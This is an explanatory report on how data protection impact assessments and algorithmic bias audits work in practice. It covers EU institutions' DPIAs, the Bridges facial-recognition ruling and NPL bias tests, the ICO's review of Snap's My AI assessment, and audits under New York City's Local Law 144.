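| A record of the DPO's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 had one |
| A record that the institution consulted representatives of the people affected | 3 had one |

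A missing record does not prove that nobody asked the DPO. The 37 weak risk assessments are more serious, because the law requires a risk assessment and the whole DPIA depends on it. García Sánchez noted "lots of box-ticking", unexplained numerical risk scores, and risks that an institution had identified and then ignored. One assessment referred to "possible measures" without naming any. Many relied too heavily on information security methods, which are good at finding ways for data to leak but not at finding harm from a system that works as planned.

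Several institutions said they had never consulted the EDPS because their measures always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but more than it received. Some of these institutions may have been right, but many of the files the EDPS read had unexplained scores or weak risk assessments, which gave it good reason to doubt that every institution was.

The survey excluded by design any project that an institution had referred to the EDPS. The EDPS also limited its report to administrative data, which leaves out the police and judicial work of bodies such as Europol.

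### What practitioners report, and whether DPIAs work

Evidence from outside the EU institutions comes mainly from the people who carry out the assessments. For *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023) held focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, a few months before the GDPR took effect, and again in November 2019. Participants in the second round thought awareness of data protection had clearly improved, but they were less happy with the assessments. They found manuals and templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and much less useful for thinking about how to protect people. Most privacy professionals have no training in risk assessment, and they found it harder to estimate how likely a harm was than how bad it would be. They also described companies that claimed full compliance on evidence as thin as staff training.

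The groups were small and only partly overlapped, so the differences between the two rounds may reflect who attended. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar findings from a more recent survey, which collected 29 usable responses in spring 2025 from people who had taken part in DPIAs. Ninety percent used text templates, and 17% had a representative of the affected people on the team. Only 59% reviewed a DPIA when the processing changed, though others did so on a fixed schedule, and 7% never reviewed theirs. Two respondents (7%) said their organisation published the results. The most common difficulties were the complexity of the processing (79%) and lack of time (59%).

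Most of these respondents (58%) nevertheless rated their results good or very good, and only one rated them poor. Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks and suspect that their respondents are more engaged with data protection than average, so the high ratings may be deserved, but nobody outside checked the assessments. The EDPS read the files it received and found almost half of them weak on the central question.

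Little is known about whether DPIAs make systems safer. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how organisations use privacy impact assessments, the broader and older method from which the DPIA developed. The review kept 45 studies from 746 initial results. Only four were quantitative, and many of the 28 qualitative ones had methodological weaknesses. Researchers disagree even about how common the assessments are, with some describing them as widespread and others finding that practitioners rarely knew of or used them.

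Iwaya and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the assessments are effective, but this does not show that they fail. To find out whether they work, a researcher would have to compare similar projects with and without an assessment, or check whether the running system has the safeguards that the assessment promised. Interviews with the people who wrote the assessment cannot answer the question.

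### Regulators do judge the substance

Authorities can examine whether a risk assessment is adequate as well as whether a document exists. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviews 177 decisions from 24 countries, all issued before 2024, on Article 25(1) of the GDPR. That article requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. Dewitte argues that this duty must be read with Article 35, since nobody can choose suitable safeguards without assessing the risks. He grouped the decisions by what the authorities wanted controllers to do, and in the largest group the authorities criticised a missing or inadequate risk assessment.

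The Irish authority found that Facebook had not properly considered the risks to children whose contact details Instagram made public after they switched to a business account. The Polish authority reprimanded a waste company that had printed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine with COVID-19, because the company's risk assessment had overlooked human behaviour as a source of risk. In a case about twelve data breaches at Meta, the Irish authority also found that internal wiki pages were not sufficient proof of security on their own, because they gave only a "high level overview" of the measures.

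Regulators sometimes ask for more documentation as well. The Belgian authority told a private individual whose cameras partly faced the neighbours to keep a register of the filming. These decisions are good evidence that a regulator can find a vague or superficial file inadequate. They are much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because a review of decisions leaves out the weak assessments that no authority examined.

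### The 2026 template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has drafted a common template. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced it in April and invited comments until 9 June. Organisations may use other templates, but every national authority is to adopt the final version or align its own template with it. The law firm Matheson noted in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that a pending EU proposal could make a common template compulsory.

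The form follows the order of Article 35, from the description of the processing to a final decision. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) sets out what belongs in each field, and several fields address weaknesses the EDPS had found.

- Risks: the controller lists the harms that could occur even if everything works as designed separately from those caused by errors, accidents and attacks. An assessment that covers only information security would leave the first of these fields empty.
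- Necessity: the controller provides evidence that the processing works and that it considered less intrusive alternatives.
- Safeguards: the controller marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. "Implemented" means that it operates in the live system, "not just on paper", and that there is evidence it works.
- Scoring: the controller explains its scales and rates the risks before and after any additional measures. An extremely serious harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is, so the clinic's score of 4 would not settle the matter.
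- Consultation: the controller records the DPO's advice and what it did in response. It also records the views of the people affected, or explains why it did not involve them.

At the end of the form, the controller chooses whether to abandon the project, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead with conditions. The controller doesn't have to explain this choice, even though the rest of the form is full of requests for justification.

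Controllers must complete a DPIA before processing starts, so in the safeguards field they can truthfully mark many safeguards only as "planned". These entries become evidence about the real system only if someone revisits them after launch. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked the EDPB for a specific prompt listing the changes that should trigger a review, including the addition of AI features.

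### Whether templates help

A common form makes assessments comparable. An authority that receives fifty of them can look for the necessity test in the same place each time and see who left it out. CEDPO also expects a shared structure to help controllers document their reasoning more clearly and to make authorities' expectations more predictable. A small organisation without a specialist may find questions in the form that nobody there would have thought to ask.

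The danger is that people fill in the fields without investigating. A project manager can write "access controls in place" in a few seconds, while finding out who can open the records may take days, and the field is complete either way. CEDPO warned that some organisations may treat a DPIA as a "documentation formality", and asked the EDPB to state that DPIAs need people who know the technology and the business as well as the law. Most of Hansen's respondents complained of a lack of time, which makes the quick answer more tempting.

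The EDPS's experience supports both sides. In the 2024 survey, some templates had no place for risks the institution had already identified during screening, so the assessment left those risks out. García Sánchez remarked that good templates do not guarantee good DPIAs, but bad templates always produce bad ones. The best results came from checklists with full written instructions, examples and counterexamples, especially where the controller had to give a reason for every box it ticked. A written reason is harder to copy from another file than a tick, and it gives a reader something to challenge. The EDPB's draft has much of what worked.

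Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) usually have no outside reader who could compare them. In *dpialab contributes to EDPB public consultation on the DPIA template and explainer* (2026), the Brussels research group d.pia.lab welcomed the common method and proposed public repositories of DPIA results and closer coordination with the impact assessments that the AI Act requires. The EDPB's draft requires controllers only to state whether they intend to publish their DPIAs. Unless controllers start publishing them, the authorities will be almost the only outsiders able to make the comparisons that a common template allows.

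## Two impact assessments examined: police facial recognition and Snap's chatbot

A court and a regulator have each closely examined a British DPIA. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's DPIA for live facial recognition. In 2023 and 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reviewed five versions of the DPIA that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote for its chatbot. A sceptic could conclude that enforcement fixed only the documents, while a more favourable reading is that examining them exposed unanswered questions about the systems.

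### Live facial recognition in South Wales

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist. The software reduces each face to a set of measurements, scores its similarity to each face on the list, and alerts an operator if a score reaches a threshold. On most systems the user can change this threshold. Lowering it catches more of the people on the list but also produces more false alerts.

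South Wales Police led the national trials, using NeoFace Watch, a program from the Japanese company NEC. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes about 50 deployments between May 2017 and April 2019, in which the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces. An officer reviewed each alert before anyone approached the person, and the system immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone whose face did not match.

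Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the case after two of these deployments. On 21 December 2017 he was in a shopping street where the police were looking for 919 people, including everyone they suspected of a crime in their area. The system produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 he was protesting outside a defence exhibition, where the system made one correct match and the police arrested nobody.

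In its DPIA, the force explained how the system worked and how long it would keep the data. It acknowledged that people might find the technology intrusive and that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, was relevant. It concluded that using the system would be lawful if officers followed the procedure it had set out. It also said it intended to process "as many individuals as possible".

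### Why the DPIA was deficient

Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. One of the two judges was Haddon-Cave, who had investigated the Nimrod crash ten years earlier. The judges held that a DPIA fails if its writer works from a "demonstrably false" basis or in a way that is "clearly lacking". They thought the force had made a conscientious assessment. According to the legal blog Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, the force's documents had "just about passed muster" in the High Court.

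The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the force to write a DPIA. That section is part of the UK's data protection rules for law enforcement, which parallel the GDPR and require a DPIA to have much the same content.

The appeal judges objected mainly that the rules gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist, which could include "persons where intelligence is required", and where to place the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. The force had written its DPIA on the basis that it was complying with Article 8, so it had failed to assess the risks that this freedom created or to propose measures against them.

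The judges did not consider the DPIA superficial. They rejected some criticisms from Bridges's lawyers and the ICO because the force had described the mass scanning and discussed Article 8. They left others undecided, including the complaint that the DPIA ignored possible racial and gender bias, because these fell outside the ground of appeal. They thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that the number of other people affected did not give it more weight.

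Someone checking the DPIA against a list of required headings would probably have passed it, as the High Court did. The defect was in the rules for using the cameras, and to find it the force would have had to ask what stopped an officer from adding almost anyone to the watchlist.

### What the force knew about bias

Bridges also won under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never followed it with another. Bridges complained that the force had not tried to find out whether NeoFace was biased, though he did not claim that it was.

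The force relied partly on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. About 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched were "white north European", and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert.

That missing figure matters because the relevant comparison is

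false alert rate for a group = false alerts in the group ÷ people from the group who passed the cameras.

If 5% of passers-by belonged to other ethnic groups, their 1.5% share of the false alerts would put their false-alert rate at less than a third of the rate for white people. If they made up only 1% of passers-by, the same share would put their rate at about one and a half times the rate for white people. The force could not recover what share of passers-by they were, because its privacy safeguard deleted the data on everyone who did not match.

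Anil Jain, a computer scientist who testified for Bridges, said that a thorough evaluation would require knowing the demographic make-up of the faces on which NEC had trained the software. An NEC manager replied that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that NEC might have good reasons for secrecy, but held that a public authority could not meet its own duty by relying on a supplier that would not let anyone check its claims.

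South Wales Police also pointed to the officer who reviewed each alert. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that a human check did not show whether the software, NeoFace, was biased. The force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" on that point, directly or through independent testing. The judges did not find that NeoFace was biased.

### Testing the software

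An outside laboratory can measure bias without seeing the training data, by running the software on people whose identity and ethnicity it knows. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, did this for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police in 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for NeoFace version 4.

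About 400 people, including extras from acting agencies and teenage police cadets, walked repeatedly past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory then replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. It estimated false alert rates for each group by searching with still photographs of the volunteers and scaling the results to a watchlist of 10,000, close to the size the Metropolitan Police used.

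| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, Black men | False alerts, Asian men | False alerts, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 4,600 | under 1 in 10,000 |
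| 0.58 | 88% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

The rates for Asian and White women were below 1 in 10,000 at every threshold. With a watchlist of 1,000, more typical of South Wales, no group had a rate above 1 in 30,000, even at a threshold of 0.56.

In the live video, 33 volunteers had false matches at a setting of 0.56 against the full watchlist. Twenty-two of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks, a statistically significant imbalance. Mansfield judged the software equitable at settings of 0.60 (the default) and above, and recommended that police use those settings where possible.

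The evidence at 0.60 is weaker than that verdict suggests. Seven volunteers had false matches, too few for the laboratory's analysis to show a significant difference. None of the seven was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. If every group were equally at risk, this would happen only about 1.5% of the time (0.55 to the power of seven). That calculation is rough and tests a pattern noticed only after the results were in, so it is a reason to test more people but does not establish bias. The software also recognised Black women less often than other groups at 0.60 (83%, against 91% for Asian women). The *p*-value for Black women compared with everyone else was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

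The test conditions were favourable. The laboratory had photographed the volunteers within a day or two of their walks and asked them not to look down at their phones. The software was also much more accurate than earlier versions, so the results cannot show whether the version Bridges encountered was biased.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a later test of another company's software on the same video, with thresholds on a different scale. At 55, a setting that police have used in some deployments, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 others, with a watchlist of 18,000. NPL found no significant difference between groups at that setting. At 50, it judged the software not equitable, because the differences were significant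 and the worst-affected group had a false alert rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests for most operations. A report that called this software "equitable" without giving the threshold could therefore be wrong for some deployments.

### Police use up to 2026

Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* reports that officials from both forces said the 2023 results gave them confidence to resume using the technology. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre had earlier audited three police uses and called for a ban in public spaces. The centre welcomed the independent testing and better accuracy, but thought more work was needed to make police use fair, transparent and accountable.

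Police use of facial recognition has since grown. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, and says the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans. Opposition continues, and in August 2026 eight civil society groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

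The Home Office announced in November 2026 that it would legislate on live facial recognition. Police could use it only in areas where they believe wanted people could be present, and the technology would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. These plans address both the choice of location and the testing for bias, which the Court of Appeal had criticised six years earlier.

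The case could have affected police practice as well as documents, because a real limit on who goes on a watchlist changes whom the police can look for. But some evidence supports the view that it repaired only documents. The judges granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The force could have answered the criticism of its DPIA with a narrower policy and a revised text, and the cameras later returned in greater numbers.

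The equality finding is much stronger evidence for the favourable reading. In 2020 the force did not know how often its software wrongly matched people of different ethnic groups. By 2023 it had those figures and knew the threshold below which Black people faced more false alerts. The judgment probably contributed, because the judges had urged every force to make such checks, but the police said in *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) that they wanted to understand how the algorithms performed in operational conditions. Either way, the DPIA ruling did not raise the question of bias. The judges examined it only because Bridges had a separate claim under equality law.

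### Five versions of Snap's assessment

Snap's chatbot, My AI, answers questions inside Snapchat using a language model from OpenAI. When a user writes to it, Snap sends OpenAI the message and some earlier ones, along with whether the user is under 18 and, if the user has allowed it, their approximate location. If the message suggests that the user might buy something, Snap also shares it with Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement. In My AI's first seven weeks, when only paying subscribers had access, about 35% of its daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17.

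The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out how Snap launched the chatbot and revised its DPIA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Date of the first DPIA |
| 27 February 2023 | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Date of the second DPIA |
| 19 April 2023 | Snap opens My AI to all UK users |
| 19 May 2023 | Date of the third DPIA; the ICO formally demands every version |
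| 26 May 2023 | Date of the fourth DPIA |
| 6 October 2023 | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November 2023 | Snap submits the fifth DPIA |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth DPIA and closes the case |

Snap had at first declined an informal request for the DPIA, calling it a "live document". In the preliminary notice, the ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate assessment.

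The ICO's criticisms of the first four versions included these:

- Snap had not adequately explained how it used people's messages for advertising, or how long it kept each kind of data.
- It had not considered how a chatbot might change what people disclose, compared with a search engine, or the risks of handling sensitive data on a large scale.
- It rated risks with single words such as "probable" and "significant" and gave no reasons.
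- It wrote that teenagers faced "compounded" risks, but the first two versions contained no extra measures to protect them.
- It claimed that internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, without explaining what the policies were.

In the first three versions of its assessment, Snap relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. It later moved that warning to a support page without giving a reason, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. Anyone relying on those versions after the move would have thought that users still saw the warning when they first opened the chatbot.

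### The word "high"

All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as "accepted". A high remaining risk would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch, which it had not done. Snap said the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the risk had been judged medium in meetings just before the launch, and that nobody had noticed the wrong word as the team copied it from version to version.

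The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's account but accepted it, and found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. Snap said its detailed risk analysis was in separate internal documents, so the early DPIAs may understate how much thought went into the launch. Even so, if the explanation is correct, Snap's staff approved or updated the DPIA four times without correcting the entry that determined whether Snap had to consult the ICO. Snap based its decision to launch on meetings and other files, while the DPIA recorded a different conclusion.

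### What the fifth version added, and whether the chatbot changed

In the fifth version, Snap described how data moved, step by step, between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave retention periods and user numbers. For each of seven risks, it explained the likelihood and severity, the effect of its safeguards, and why it had rejected other measures. It separately assessed the risks to teenagers against the 15 principles of the ICO's code for children's online services.

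The ICO accepted this as a proper assessment but took no position on several of Snap's conclusions. For example, Snap had argued that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but did not decide whether Snap was right. It also did not decide whether Snap was entitled to keep most conversations until the user deleted them. Its decision covers compliance from 22 November 2023, so the ICO made no final ruling on whether Snap had broken the law during the nine months when My AI operated under the earlier assessments.

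Snap made two documented changes to the product around the end of the investigation. It reworded the notice for new users in December 2023, which brought the notice back into line with the DPIA, and by February 2024 it had given parents a switch to turn My AI off on a teenager's account. The fifth DPIA describes other protections for teenagers, including instructions to give age-appropriate answers, but at least part of that arrangement was older, since Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it was already passing users' age bracket to OpenAI. The decision reports no test of the chatbot's answers before or after the investigation, so it provides no evidence that the answers became safer.

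In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice, citing alleged risks and harms to young users. In June 2025 the state of Utah sued Snap, alleging, among other things, that the chatbot harmed children. These allegations do not establish that the chatbot was unsafe or that the ICO was wrong about the DPIA.

The sceptical reading fits Snap better than it fits South Wales Police. The ICO had threatened to stop the chatbot's use of UK data, and Snap removed the threat mainly by writing a fuller assessment. The ICO's summary of its decisions describes the revised DPIA as the result of the investigation. The favourable reading has some support, because the ICO's questions drew attention to the missing warning and the lack of measures for teenagers, and Snap changed what users and parents saw. To learn whether those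 changes reduced the risks, the ICO would have needed evidence such as test conversations from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the changes.

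## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, but since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to obtain an independent audit every year and post the main figures on their websites. The figures compare how applicants of each sex and race fared when employers used the tool.

### What the law requires

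The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a bias audit when employers and employment agencies use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. The law defines such a tool as one that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

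The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the phrase "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. The law applies only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

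The law can apply to one employer and not another even when both use the same program to score résumés. If one employer gives the score 40% of the weight, a skills test 35% and the recruiter's opinion 25%, the law applies because the score counts more than any other criterion. If the other gives the score 40% and the recruiter's opinion 60%, the law doesn't apply unless someone uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

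An employer within the law has three main duties.

- Audit: an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either.
- Publication: before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, together with the date on which it began using the tool.
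- Notice: at least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but DCWP's rule states that employers do not have to provide one. An applicant who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

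DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

Under the penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York, an employer pays $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day the employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify an applicant.

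### How an auditor calculates the ratios

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants from the group who move forward ÷ all applicants from the group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. DCWP's rule includes an example, a fictional audit of a résumé screener. Four of the audit's 14 combined groups show how the calculation works.

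| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group. The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether a procedure unlawfully discriminates.

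The 0.79 ratio in the city's example is based on only 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor could leave this ratio out, because the rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The published summary would still have to give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

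Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. The published audit would still report 1.0 because it counts the applicants above the median, not those the employer interviews.

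Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of DCWP's fictional examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP tells employers to consult them before deciding what to do about a poor result.

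### Null compliance

The law sets no pass mark, so it depends on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers whose tools look unfair, which gives employers a reason to choose better tools and vendors a reason to make them. This works only if employers publish their audits and applicants find them.

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

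Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The share of covered employers that posted the required audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law applied to all 391, to 100%, if it applied only to the 18 that posted one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but cannot call that a violation, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it.

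A missing audit has several possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may not have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit on a page that is hard to find, or be keeping a completed audit private to reduce its legal risk. Only some of these explanations are innocent, and a job seeker can't tell from the employer's website which one applies.

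Employers can have a strong financial incentive not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), while a federal discrimination case or a private lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a low impact ratio gives potential claimants evidence that they would otherwise struggle to get. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may help explain why nearly all the ratios in their sample were above 0.8.

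Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid hiring software altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. The law changed what these employers did, but it may not have made hiring fairer. An employer that returns to human screening needs no audit and does not have to publish how its recruiters treat different groups.

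### What researchers found in 116 audits

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), examined the quality of the audits that employers, vendors and auditors published. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a job position separately. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although by an industry estimate more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison has the same limitation as the student survey.

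Their results are compatible with those of Wright and colleagues, although they look much worse. In the earlier sample, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, while in the later one, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit may contain 20 or more ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one that low (1 − 0.96²⁰). A buyer who hears that a tool had "a ratio below 0.8" should therefore ask how many ratios the auditor calculated and how many people were in the group with the low ratio.

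All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured White applicants over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed fewer clear trends.

### Invented applicants and pooled data

An auditor should normally use historical data from employers' actual use of the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has set no standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not tell what the remaining 9% used.

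Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. The tool did not produce these scores, so they cannot be used to assess it. If the auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, about half of each group will be above the median and the impact ratios will be close to 1, however biased the real software is. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Test data can be useful when real people or realistic résumés go through the tool, as the volunteers did in the National Physical Laboratory's trials of facial recognition. DCWP's rules allow both kinds of test data, provided that the summary explains where the data came from.

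Historical data can also mislead, because an auditor may combine data from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data, and a first-time user can do so without contributing any. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. They may set different cut-off scores, so a tool that has little effect on one employer's applicants may exclude many of another's.

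A hypothetical example shows how pooling can hide a disparity.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers together | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| A tenth employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| All ten together | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The tenth employer could post the combined audit, which shows a ratio of 0.94, and applicants reading it would not see that the employer's own ratio was 0.40. Pooling has a legitimate purpose, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. The auditor could solve this by publishing the employer's own figures beside the combined ones, with a warning about small numbers.

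Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed likely to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling may explain this, and the rules permit it. But a reader who took the reports as four separate reassuring results would be counting the same evidence several times.

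Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish, and in 62% they could not identify the job. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from the software or from the applicants. At least one impact ratio was above 1 in 54% of audits. That is impossible under the official definition, which compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so auditors must have been choosing the comparison group in different ways.

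Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. These are examples of audit-washing, which is easier without an official pass mark because each auditor can set its own.

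### How missing data can change a result

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors to guess. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculations and reports how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with known data.

To find out how much this could matter, they calculated the most extreme selection rates that the missing applicants could produce. For any group,

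lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants).

The group's selection rate is lowest if every unknown applicant belongs to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing each rate by the comparison group's rate gives the range of possible impact ratios.

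Suppose an audit includes 100 applicants known to belong to a group, 40 of whom the tool selected, and 50 applicants of unknown background. The comparison group's selection rate is 0.5.

| Assumption | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the unknown applicants, as the published audit does | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All 50 belong to the group, none selected | 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
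| All 50 belong to the group, all selected | 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |

The published figure of 0.80 equals the four-fifths threshold, but the true figure could indicate anything from a serious disadvantage to a clear advantage.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They considered it unlikely that the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, so they repeated the calculation assuming that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The share fell to 28%.

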